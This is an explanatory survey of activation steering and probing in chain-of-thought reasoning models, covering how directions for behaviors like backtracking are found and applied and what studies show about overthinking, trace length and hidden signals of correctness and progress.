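# Steering reasoning behaviors in chain-of-thought models

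## Reasoning models and how activation steering works

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download. The chain of thought for one problem is called a trace and can run to thousands of words. It contains the steps of a solution, along with re-checks, expressions of doubt, abandoned attempts and fresh starts.

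Activation steering changes a model's behavior as it generates text, without changing its weights. The model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations, and some behaviors correspond to a recognizable direction in the space of those numbers. Steering moves the activations along such a direction. Researchers had already steered truthfulness and refusal this way. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) then applied the method to behaviors such as backtracking. Some later work aims to make reasoning traces shorter or more accurate, and some examines how reasoning training affects a model's internal representations, which is harder to establish.

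### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Both main ways of making a reasoning model start from a base model, the network produced by pretraining on a large body of text.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes the procedure for R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor of R1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. Each attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning between the required tags. The algorithm then scored each attempt against the rest of its group:

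A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, the others get 0, and the format reward is the same for all. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

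This reward does not score re-checking or doubt. Yet the traces grew longer over training, and words from a list of reflective terms, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and spiked only after step 8,000 of 10,400. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

It is less clear whether RL created these habits or amplified ones the base model already had. DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that the base model's web data included many answers written by OpenAI models. As a check, the company used RL to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released a month before o1. The RL-trained version scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. o1's traces can't have been the source in that case, but human mathematical writing, which also contains plenty of second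 thoughts, could have been.

To train R1, DeepSeek-AI first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then alternated RL with more fine-tuning.

Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate traces from a stronger reasoning model, using ordinary next-token prediction instead of trial and error. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 800,000 samples generated with R1, with no RL stage. Distillation worked better than RL alone at 32 billion parameters, the one size where the company compared them. The distilled model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a Qwen base model scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of RL.

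Many steering studies use these distilled models, since steering requires access to activations and the smaller ones take little compute to run. Their results may not apply to RL-trained models, because a distilled model learned to write "wait" by imitating R1, whereas an RL-trained model developed the habit while being rewarded for correct answers. Venhoff and colleagues studied only distilled models and left open whether their findings apply to RL-trained ones.

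### Behaviors in a trace

Here is an invented trace for the question "How many two-digit numbers are divisible by 3 but not by 2?"

| Text of the trace | Label |
|---|---|
| The two-digit multiples of 3 run from 12 to 99, so there are (99 − 12)/3 + 1 = 30. | Deduction |
| Maybe half of them are odd. In 12, 15, 18, 21, two of the four are. | Example-testing |
| I'm not sure that holds all the way to 99, though. | Expressed uncertainty |
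| Let me drop that and count the multiples of 6 instead. | Backtracking |
| Those run from 12 to 96, so there are 15, which leaves 30 − 15 = 15. | Deduction |
| Wait, let me re-check the 30. There are 33 multiples of 3 up to 99, minus 3, 6 and 9. Yes, 30. | Reflection |

Deduction draws a conclusion from the current approach and assumptions. Example-testing tries a working hypothesis on particular cases. Expressed uncertainty is doubt stated in the text, which may or may not match an internal signal that tracks the chance of error. Backtracking abandons the current line of reasoning and tries another. Reflection re-checks or reconsiders earlier steps and may well leave them unchanged. A thought switch is any move from one solution approach to another, so the fourth line of the trace also counts as one.

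Researchers draw the boundaries between these behaviors differently. *Reflection Steering* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats verification, uncertainty, backtracking, self-correction and changes of strategy as markers of reflection. A "reflection" direction from one paper may therefore overlap heavily with a "backtracking" direction from another.

Two further terms describe whether the behavior helped. Overthinking means continuing to reason after more reasoning has stopped helping. *Don't Overthink It* (2025), a survey by Yue, Du and colleagues, describes two common forms: a full chain of thought for a question like "What is 2 + 3?", and loops of self-doubt in which the model keeps rechecking correct intermediate results. Underthinking means dropping promising lines of reasoning before working them through. The invented trace has a little of both. Its last line confirms a count that was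 already right, and the idea it abandoned in the fourth line was also right, since exactly half of the 30 multiples are odd. The labels alone don't show whether a step was useful, so a method that suppresses all backtracking or reflection will remove useful instances along with wasteful ones unless something else separates them.

### The residual stream and the difference of means

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, keeps one vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) gives a plain account of how it works. The vector starts out as a representation of the token and its position. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from this and earlier positions, and then a small network called an MLP processes each position separately. Both read the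 vector h, compute something from it and add the result back:

h ← h + f(h)

After the last layer, a final linear map converts the vector into a score for every possible next token. The vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an early model, according to *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026). Reasoning models use longer vectors. All components add their outputs to the stream, so a vector that a researcher adds has the same form as the model's own contributions, and every later layer can read it.

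The usual way to find a direction for a behavior is the difference of means. Researchers collect activations from one layer at positions where the behavior occurs (D₊) and at positions where it does not (D₋), then subtract the averages:

u = (mean of h over D₊) − (mean of h over D₋)

Suppose the activations are two-dimensional, and are (4, 5) and (6, 7) at two backtracking positions and (1, 1) and (3, 3) at two other positions. The means are (5, 6) and (2, 2), and their difference is u = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the unit vector is v = (0.6, 0.8).

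Venhoff and colleagues used a variant that subtracts the mean over the whole dataset, including the positions with the behavior. In the example, that overall mean is (3.5, 4), and subtracting it gives (1.5, 2), which points the same way as u and is half as long. If a fraction p of the averaged positions show the behavior, the variant gives (1 − p)u. The choice affects only the vector's length, which researchers usually rescale.

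The choice of D₊ and D₋ matters far more. Venhoff and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the sentences of each trace. For one of their models, Hu and colleagues instead contrasted prompts that encouraged reflection with prompts that told the model to commit without revisiting. Yue and colleagues describe a third approach, which subtracts the activations of a model that reasons briefly from those of one that reasons at length.

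In each case, the subtraction captures everything that differs on average between the two groups. For instance, reflective passages tend to come later in a trace and cover different content, so Hu and colleagues argue that a raw mean difference for reflection mixes in signals of position, length and general reasoning. Researchers name a direction after the behavior they used to sort their data, but the direction may not isolate that behavior.

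### Adding a direction and removing a projection

The simplest form of steering adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream at one or more layers, at each token the model generates:

h′ = h + αv

The steering coefficient α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α steers away from the behavior. The projection of h on v, written vᵀh, measures how much of the direction the activation already contains. For h = (2, 1) and the v found above, the projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. With α = 2, the steered activation is (3.2, 2.6), and its projection is 4.

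Projection removal shrinks only the part of the activation that lies along v:

h′ = h − (1 − α)vvᵀh

Here v must have unit length and α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 1 nothing changes, at α = 0 the whole component disappears, and at α = 0.5 half of it stays, which turns (2, 1) into (1.4, 0.2). The two operations come apart when activations differ in how much of the direction they contain:

| Activation h | Projection vᵀh | Subtracting 2v | Full projection removal |
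|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (4, −3) | 0 | (2.8, −4.6) | (4, −3) |

Removal and subtraction give the same result for the activation whose projection is 2. The other activation has no component along the direction, so removal leaves it unchanged, while subtraction still moves it by the full amount. Hu and colleagues chose removal because a large fixed shift can move an activation far from the values the model normally works with. But removal can't induce a behavior, so making a model backtrack more requires adding the direction.

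Values of α can't always be compared across papers. A larger α means stronger steering in the additive formula but weaker steering in the removal formula. Even additive coefficients are comparable only if the vectors have the same scale. Venhoff and colleagues scaled each vector to the length of the average activation at its layer, so a coefficient of 1 in their setup makes a large change to the activation.

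Later layers can magnify an edit, so the size of the edit does not determine the size of its effect. This can happen even with projection removal, which never lengthens the vector it edits. Hu and colleagues tested this by editing one layer at a time on five mathematics traces. For 43 of 44 layers, the change was larger at the final layer than at the edited layer, and edits in early layers tended to grow most.

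### Probes, sparse autoencoders and whether a signal is used

A probe is a small classifier or regression model trained to predict some property from another model's hidden states, or internal activations. A researcher might record the activation at the end of each reasoning step, label the step's result as right or wrong, and fit a logistic regression to predict the label from the activation. If the probe predicts well on new traces, the activations contain information about correctness.

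A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It learns to reconstruct the activation accurately while keeping nearly all features at zero. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that each dictionary feature will respond to just one. Each feature has a direction in activation space, so researchers can also use it for steering. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that many extracted features may play no causal role or be artifacts of the method.

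Probes have a similar limit. Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates that rise and fall together, but only the first affects the next token. A probe on the second coordinate could predict backtracking perfectly, even though changing that coordinate wouldn't affect the output. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) explains that recovering a property from a representation doesn't show that the output depends on it, and that the way to test this is to remove the property during the computation.

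If additive steering with a vector produces more backtracking, then adding that vector at that strength is enough to cause backtracking, but the model might ordinarily backtrack through some other mechanism. Removing the vector's direction comes closer to testing what the model relies on, provided that removing an arbitrary direction of similar size doesn't have the same effect.

### Decoding settings and token caps

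At each step the model assigns every possible next token a score, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token. Sampling divides each score by a setting called temperature, converts the results to probabilities, and draws a token at random according to them. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the only candidates are "so" with a score of 2 and "wait" with a score of 1. Sampling picks "wait" 27% of the time at temperature 1 and 16% of the time at temperature 0.6, while greedy decoding never picks it. Most setups also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *DoubtLess* (2026) lists the recommended values for Qwen3 in thinking mode as temperature 0.6, k = 20 and p = 0.95.

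Greedy decoding makes steered and unsteered runs easy to compare because it involves almost no randomness, but it suits reasoning models poorly. DeepSeek-AI found that it led to more repetition in long outputs, so they evaluated R1 at temperature 0.6 and averaged over 4 to 64 responses per question.

Sampling also adds noise to benchmark scores. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that scores varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points, and varied most on small benchmarks. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. They recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks of that size, so a gain of two or three points from one run on AIME is little evidence of improvement.

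A token cap is the maximum output length in an evaluation. When a trace hits the cap, generation stops, usually before the final answer, and the grader counts the problem as wrong. This can make a method that shortens traces look as if it improves reasoning. Take an invented test of 100 problems with a cap of 8,000 tokens:

| | Unsteered | Steered to be shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with unlimited length | 80 | 76 |
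| Traces longer than 8,000 tokens | 20 | 4 |
| Of those, correct if allowed to finish | 15 | 3 |
| Score with the cap | 65 | 73 |

This model lost four correct answers because of steering, but the benchmark shows a gain of eight. If the length cap were high enough for every trace to finish, the benchmark would show a loss.

Token caps can cut off enough responses to affect results. In *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025), an 8,000-token cap cut off 17% of one small model's responses and 10% of those from another that wrote shorter traces. Hochlehnert and colleagues found caps from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens in published evaluations of open-weight reasoning models, and their own tests confirmed that lowering the cap lowers accuracy. Venhoff and colleagues used greedy decoding with a 1,000-token cap. They measured how often behaviors occurred, not accuracy, so the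 cap's main effect was to exclude everything after the first 1,000 tokens of longer traces.

Truncation explains only part of the link between response length and error. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer responses were more often wrong even among those that finished well short of the cap. But hard problems produce both long traces and wrong answers, so this pattern alone is no reason to expect that shortening a trace would correct its answer.

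## What reasoning traces show about re-checking and wasted steps

Before adding or removing a behavior by steering, it helps to know whether the behavior does any good. The cheapest evidence comes from reading traces and counting what they contain. Much of the vocabulary for this comes from Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, who asked why some base models gain far more than others from the same RL training. Their test was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target. They looked for four behaviors, shown here with invented examples for the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32:

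| Behavior | Example |
|---|---|
| Verification | 30 + 4 − 3 is 31, which is one short. |
| Backtracking | Adding won't get there, so I'll try multiplying. |
| Subgoal setting | First I'll make an 8 out of 25, 30 and 3. |
| Backward chaining | 32 is 8 × 4, so I need an 8 from the other numbers. |

Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, both base models with 3 billion parameters, started at similarly low accuracy. After 250 steps of RL, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. GPT-4o-mini labeled four behaviors in their outputs, and Qwen showed more of each even before RL.

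To test whether this head start mattered, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed the behaviors, then repeated the RL. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen. Fine-tuning on chains of thought that were empty, or padded to the same length with placeholder tokens, left Llama at 30–35%. Examples that displayed the behaviors but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. When the examples contained all four behaviors, RL strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two.

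These results concern what a model of one size can learn from RL in one game. They don't show that a particular re-check corrects a particular answer. Written checks are also an incomplete record of checking. Late in training, Qwen stopped commenting on its attempts and tried combinations until one worked, so counting verification phrases would make it look as if checking had declined.

### Behaviors that training adds and behaviors that accompany right answers

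Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared reasoning models with models not trained for long reasoning. They covered 15 open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, some of which also take images, on six benchmarks. GPT-4o marked which of nine behaviors appeared in each of 15,282 responses. For each behavior b they calculated its "behavioral lift":

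Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

The table gives six of the nine behaviors. The frequencies are for MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, and the lift is for all text-only responses.

| Behavior | Reasoning models | Other models | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the right domain knowledge | 78.9% | 74.4% | +80.3 |
| Certainty that fits the strength of the reasoning | 66.1% | 67.9% | +79.6 |
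| Recognizing missing information | 52.6% | 36.8% | +52.7 |
| Self-correction | 54.6% | 12.5% | +12.4 |
| Testing alternatives | 42.8% | 12.8% | +1.0 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 43.5% | 8.1% | −13.9 |

The three behaviors that are much more common in reasoning models have the lowest lift. Longer traces give a behavior more chances to appear, but this explains only part of the difference. When Nyandwi and colleagues sorted the text responses into five groups by length, the three behaviors were still more common in reasoning models in all but the shortest group.

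The difference also appears before RL, in two versions of OLMo-3-7B fine-tuned from the same base model. The one fine-tuned for reasoning corrected itself in 34.5% of responses and the other in 1.0%.

I trust the bottom of the table more than the top. GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labeled the responses, and it labeled 84.7% of correct text responses as having well-fitted certainty, against 0.6% of incorrect ones. It may have labeled any confident argument for a wrong answer as overconfident, in which case the well-fitted certainty label partly restates correctness. The label was also rare among lucky guesses (right answers from flawed reasoning), which suggests that it measures more than correctness, but GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses. Having the answer should matter less for the self-correction and expressed doubt labels, because those behaviors are visible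 in the text.

A behavior with a low lift can still be useful. Self-correction usually needs an error to correct, so it tends to occur in traces that have already gone wrong. Among responses with at least one detected failure, those with self-correction ended correctly 39 percentage points more often than those without it.

### Why long traces and wrong answers go together

Counts of length face a similar problem, because hard questions produce both long traces and wrong answers. Suppose length has no effect on accuracy at all, and a model writes 100 traces for easy questions and 100 for hard ones:

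| | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 72 of 80 correct (90%) | 18 of 20 correct (90%) |
| Hard questions | 6 of 20 correct (30%) | 24 of 80 correct (30%) |
| All questions | 78 of 100 correct (78%) | 42 of 100 correct (42%) |

Long traces do exactly as well as short ones on questions of the same difficulty, but pooling the questions creates a 36-point gap between them. Behavioral lift computed over pooled questions can mislead in the same way.

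Real traces get longer as problems get harder. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports longer traces at higher difficulty levels of MATH-500. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) give cleaner evidence from two 1.5-billion-parameter models, DeepScaleR and a model distilled from R1. They sampled ten responses to each question. On the MATH benchmark, wrong responses averaged more than 6,000 tokens and correct ones fewer than 3,000. They then looked only at questions that DeepScaleR answered correctly all ten times. DeepScaleR averaged 1,691 tokens on those the distilled model also always got right, and 2,833 on those it sometimes got wrong. Errors can't account for the extra length, since all of these DeepScaleR responses were correct.

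Comparing several responses to the same question removes this confound. When Su and colleagues ranked each question's ten responses by length, the distilled model was most accurate with its second-shortest responses on MATH and its fourth-shortest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. DeepScaleR did best with its shortest responses on MATH and its second-shortest on GSM8K. Accuracy fell among the longest responses in every case. The 8,000-token cap may explain some of that drop. Wrong MATH responses averaged over 6,000 tokens, so many probably hit the cap, and the longest response to a question is the most likely to be cut off.

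*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also measures length relative to other responses to the same question. Length mattered mainly on questions the model solved in some attempts but not others, and made little difference on easy questions and the hardest ones. On the questions the model solved only sometimes, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of a correct response and was lower for shorter and longer responses. The effect of shortening traces should therefore depend heavily on how many such questions a benchmark contains.

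Comparing traces on the same question also changes how behaviors relate to accuracy. Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model. On the same problem, traces with self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often than traces without it, while traces that expressed uncertainty were right about as often as those that did not (+0.6 points). In the pooled data for text reasoning models, the differences were +16.5 points for self-correction and −14.5 for expressed uncertainty. The two samples differ in models and benchmarks, but we would expect this shift if hard questions prompt both behaviors.

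The result for self-correction may not generalize. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports regressions for two tasks, controlling for the model, the individual problem and trace length. The density of self-correction did not differ significantly between right and wrong attempts in either task. Hedging was denser in wrong attempts in one task, with no clear difference in the other.

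Other studies control for length but not difficulty. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) sorted 960 traces from a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on AIME 2024 into five bands by word count. They counted recomputation, defined as the same number appearing in three or more calculations. In the shortest band, wrong traces had 14.6 instances per 100 words and correct traces had 4.9, while hedging was about equally frequent in both. However, each band mixes problems, so the short wrong traces may mostly come from different problems than the short correct ones. A problem that requires a lot of arithmetic will score high on recomputation whether or not the model answers it correctly.

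Comparing attempts at the same question still doesn't control for the quality of each attempt. A good first idea can lead to a short, confident trace and a right answer, while a bad one can lead to a long trace full of second thoughts and a wrong answer. Length and doubt would then be symptoms of the bad start. Nyandwi and colleagues make the same point about their own within-question results.

They also prompted the Qwen3 model to express doubt at every step, which lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 80.2% on MATH-500, and from 58.4% to 46.3% on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning benchmark. The prompt put doubt into nearly every trace but also changed other features of the reasoning, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of doubt alone. Still, it suggests that doubt produced on demand can hurt accuracy even where spontaneous doubt is harmless. This is relevant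 to steering, which also produces behaviors on demand.

### Reasoning past a right answer

Another approach tests whether a model could have answered correctly earlier in its trace. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) split each trace into steps at its line breaks and, after each step, inserted a phrase that made the model answer immediately. The first step at which this forced answer is right marks the least reasoning that the trace needed. They call the remaining steps verbose overthinking if the final answer is also right, and harmful overthinking if it is wrong. The harmful rate is the share of all questions that show harmful overthinking.

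On four benchmarks of questions about images, the harmful rate ranged from about 4% to 14% across five models. Two models tested on text alone had higher rates. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rate was 22% for Qwen3 and 20% for InternS1, and on AIME 2025 it was 33% for both. Stopping at the first right answer would have raised Qwen3's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 58.3% to 91.7% and cut its average trace from 373 steps to 30.

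A deployed system could not stop at the first right answer, because it would have to know the right answer to recognize it. The accuracy gain is the same quantity as the harmful rate, since both count the questions on which some forced answer was right and the final one was wrong.

Some of those early right answers will be luck. Caldarella and colleagues forced an answer after every step, and a model guessing independently among four options has a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of being right at least once in five answers. They reply that harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions (24% of solved cases) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), whereas guessing should produce the opposite pattern. This is a reasonable argument that luck isn't the whole explanation, though the two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty. I read the harmful rate as an upper estimate of how often a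 model works out the right answer and then abandons it.

A rule that doesn't need the right answer performed worse. Caldarella and colleagues stopped a trace once its forced answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. With a threshold of two, the average trace fell from 17.2 steps to 5.1 and accuracy from 66.5% to 63.2%, while the harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. Some traces leave the right answer and later return to it, and the rule can stop them before they return. For example, if the right answer is 15 and the forced answers run 12, 15, 18, 18, 15, the full trace ends correctly, but the rule stops it at the second 18.

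Dividing traces into larger units shows how a model moves between answers. In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide traces into sub-thoughts, each a self-contained stretch that arrives at an answer. They drew each trace as a graph, with a node for every distinct answer and links for verifying, correcting or backtracking. Three of their four models usually stopped exploring new answers once they reached the right one, but then verified it more than necessary. The fourth, Qwen3-235B, could reach the right answer at any stage and then kept exploring alternatives. Suppressing re-checking would address the unnecessary verification but might do little about the continued exploration.

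Zhang and colleagues define overthinking as continuing to reason once each additional sub-thought improves accuracy by less than a chosen threshold. On one set of date-arithmetic questions, Qwen3-235B scored 63.3% when made to answer after eight sub-thoughts, 62.1% after nine and 52.9% when left to finish. These scores are averages over questions, so they don't show where any single trace should stop. The experiment used greedy decoding, and the resulting repetition may have lowered the score for full traces.

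Reflection after a first complete answer rarely corrects it. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that in eight models, most reflections confirmed the existing answer, and those that changed a wrong answer to a right one usually made up less than 2% of the total. This is compatible with the benefit Nyandwi and colleagues found for self-correction, because *First Try Matters* counts only reflections after the first answer, and a model can also catch mistakes before then.

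Abandoned attempts may matter more than re-checks. Across ten reasoning models, *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that the fraction of steps in abandoned branches predicted correctness better than trace length or the amount of review. In an experiment, deleting those branches from traces significantly improved accuracy, which suggests that a failed attempt influences the reasoning that follows. Making a model backtrack sooner would shorten its failed attempts, but whatever it had already written would stay in the context.

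## What hidden states reveal about correctness, progress and planned length

A model forced to answer well before the end of its trace is often right, but stopping there requires a way to tell that the answer is correct. To find one, researchers have trained probes on the model's hidden states to predict whether an intermediate answer is right, how long a trace will be and how much of it is left. Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information, and the probe may be relying on something simpler, such as how hard the question is.

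### Correctness of intermediate answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split traces at paragraphs containing phrases such as "wait", "alternatively" and "double-check". They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract each piece's answer and compare it with the correct one, and merged pieces without an answer into a neighbor that had one. They then used the last-layer activation at each piece's final token as input to a small network that estimated the probability that the piece's answer was right. A linear probe often did as well as a larger one.

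The experiments covered five distilled models and QwQ-32B, an RL-trained model. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama, with a separate probe for each dataset. KnowLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

| Dataset | AUC | Calibration error | Accuracy | Right answers in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.05 | 77% | 71% |
| MATH | 0.84 | 0.03 | 80% | 77% |
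| AIME | 0.80 | 0.10 | 85% | 35% |
| KnowLogic | 0.67 | 0.07 | 62% | 44% |

AUC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between the probe's predicted probability and the share of answers that are correct.

Accuracy is the least informative column. If the MATH test data resemble the training data, calling every answer right would score about 77%, close to the probe's 80%. On AIME, the probe's precision (37%) and recall (38%) imply that about 12% of the test answers were right, so calling every answer wrong would score about 88%, more than the probe.

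AUC avoids this problem but has another, because it pools answers from different questions. Suppose a model gets nine of ten answers right on an easy question and three of ten right on a hard one. A probe that detects only which question is being answered could give 0.9 to every answer on the easy question and 0.3 to every answer on the hard one. It would be perfectly calibrated and have an AUC of 0.81, but it could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones on either question.

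Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on MATH to predict from the earlier paragraphs of a piece whether its answer would be right. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through, 69% halfway and 79% at its peak. AUC also rose toward the answer. The same concern applies here, since some of the early signal may reflect the difficulty of the question, which is available from the start.

The stopping test ended each trace at the first answer that the probe scored above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the distilled Llama used 24% fewer tokens on MATH and scored 88.2%, against 88.6% for full traces. With a threshold of 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers scored about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for a probe threshold of 0.8 at similar token use.

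Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode correctness but don't use it. The stopping test supports only the narrower claim that an outside observer can extract a useful signal. The probe learned from thousands of answers labeled right or wrong, and the model has no such labels when it decides whether to continue. The model might also use the signal but keep checking, since a training reward for correct answers does little to discourage extra checks. A direct test would change the signal inside the model and measure whether the model stops sooner, as experiments with confidence directions do.

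### Length predicted from the question

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether activations predict the length of a trace before the model writes any of it. They fitted a linear regression to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the activation at the last token of the prompt. On held-out MATH questions, predicted and actual lengths had a correlation above 0.8 in models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one model the correlation was 0.84, which accounts for about 70% of the variation in length.

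Harder questions produce longer traces, so activations that represent how hard a question looks will predict length even if nothing in the model sets a length in advance.

Sheng and colleagues found a direction by subtracting the mean activation for level 1 questions, the easiest of the five levels in MATH, from the mean for each higher level. The four difference vectors pointed almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means identical directions). Their magnitude grew with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra reasoning tokens. To test steering, the researchers added λ times the average of the four vectors at every layer and position, with λ from −0.2 to 0.2.

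On mathematics, subtracting the vector shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy, while the final written answer stayed about the same length. Moderate addition raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks by 0.5 to 2.4 points, depending on the model. Results on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, were less uniform. Each cell gives average reasoning tokens and accuracy:

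| λ | Distilled Qwen 7B | Distilled Qwen 14B | Distilled Qwen 32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1,022 (5.7%) | 886 (15.4%) | 266 (17.4%) | 6,490 (48.4%) |
| 0 | 6,998 (33.9%) | 6,366 (50.8%) | 5,881 (55.8%) | 8,088 (60.6%) |
| +0.1 | 7,876 (40.2%) | 5,927 (51.6%) | 6,810 (59.8%) | 8,763 (60.2%) |
| +0.2 | 8,380 (40.3%) | 5,137 (50.2%) | 7,274 (54.3%) | 9,863 (55.9%) |

The vector clearly affects length but doesn't control it cleanly. Adding it shortened the 14B model's traces. At λ = −0.2, all three distilled models scored below 25%, the expected score for guessing among four options. A model whose reasoning is cut short should still be able to guess, so strong subtraction probably also disrupts its ability to give a usable answer.

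Subtracting the vector raised the score (logit) of the token that ends the reasoning, and adding it lowered that score. Random tokens' scores changed much less. Sheng and colleagues then multiplied the ending token's score directly. On MATH-500, with a factor of 0.8, the 1.5B model used 16,159 reasoning tokens and had almost zero accuracy. A factor of 2 cut the 7B model's reasoning to 1,013 tokens, but its written answers grew from 386 tokens to 5,795 and accuracy fell from 92.2% to 56.2%. They infer that the change in the ending token's score results from planning and doesn't cause it. Multiplication is a crude intervention, though, and a small constant shift would be a fairer comparison.

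They also argue that steering does more than change the score of the ending token, because it also changes the scores of words like "wait". But the reported change for "wait" at λ = 0.2 is less than one ten-millionth, far too small to affect sampling.

Sheng and colleagues built the vector from difficulty labels, not lengths, so it may instead represent how hard a question seems. Adding it would then lengthen traces because models reason longer about hard questions, and this would not require a separate plan for length.

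### Progress through a trace

A prediction made from the question can't reflect how well the later reasoning goes. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, looked for a signal that tracks how far the model is through its reasoning. They used it to monitor progress and then shortened the reasoning by pushing the signal forward, which they call overclocking.

Adding a linear probe's direction to an activation always raises the probe's estimate of progress, so evidence that the model uses this signal has to come from the text it writes afterward. If the reasoning traces become shorter, the direction affects when the model stops, though perhaps only by making concluding phrases more likely.

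*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested how well linear probes could predict which tenth of the trace each token came from. The probes recovered relative position, but less well on longer traces.

Token count alone generally isn't enough to estimate progress, because token 1,000 can be the end of one trace and a tenth of the way through another. But if most traces in a dataset have similar lengths, the count gives a close estimate, and it would also do worst on unusually long traces. A progress probe therefore needs to beat both the token count and a length prediction made from the question.

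In *DyCon*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the number of reasoning tokens left as a measure of difficulty at each step. They took its logarithm, rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, and fitted a linear regression to predict it from activations at the ends of steps from 600 MATH problems. On unseen problems, the regression accounted for about 80% of the variation. Remaining length is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because it falls as a trace proceeds whether or not the problem is getting easier, and it includes any tokens the model wastes.

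Their system uses the estimate d to lower the scores of reflection words during generation. If a word's score exceeds the vocabulary average by m, the reduction is:

δ = (1 − d)·m when d is below a threshold, and (1 − d)·√m otherwise

With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a word 9 points above average loses 7.2 points when d is 0.2 but only 0.3 points when d is 0.9, so the model can still reflect on steps that look difficult.

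Across four models and six mathematics benchmarks, this saved between 4% and 41% of tokens, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 points. When Tu and colleagues replaced the estimate with a constant, the distilled Qwen 7B used fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.4% on MATH-500 and from 16 to 10 correct answers out of 30 on AIME 2024. Replacing the estimate with the entropy of the next-token probabilities, a simple measure of how undecided the model is, gave the same AIME score as the full method but used 11,911 tokens instead of 10,906.

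### Answers readable before the trace reaches them

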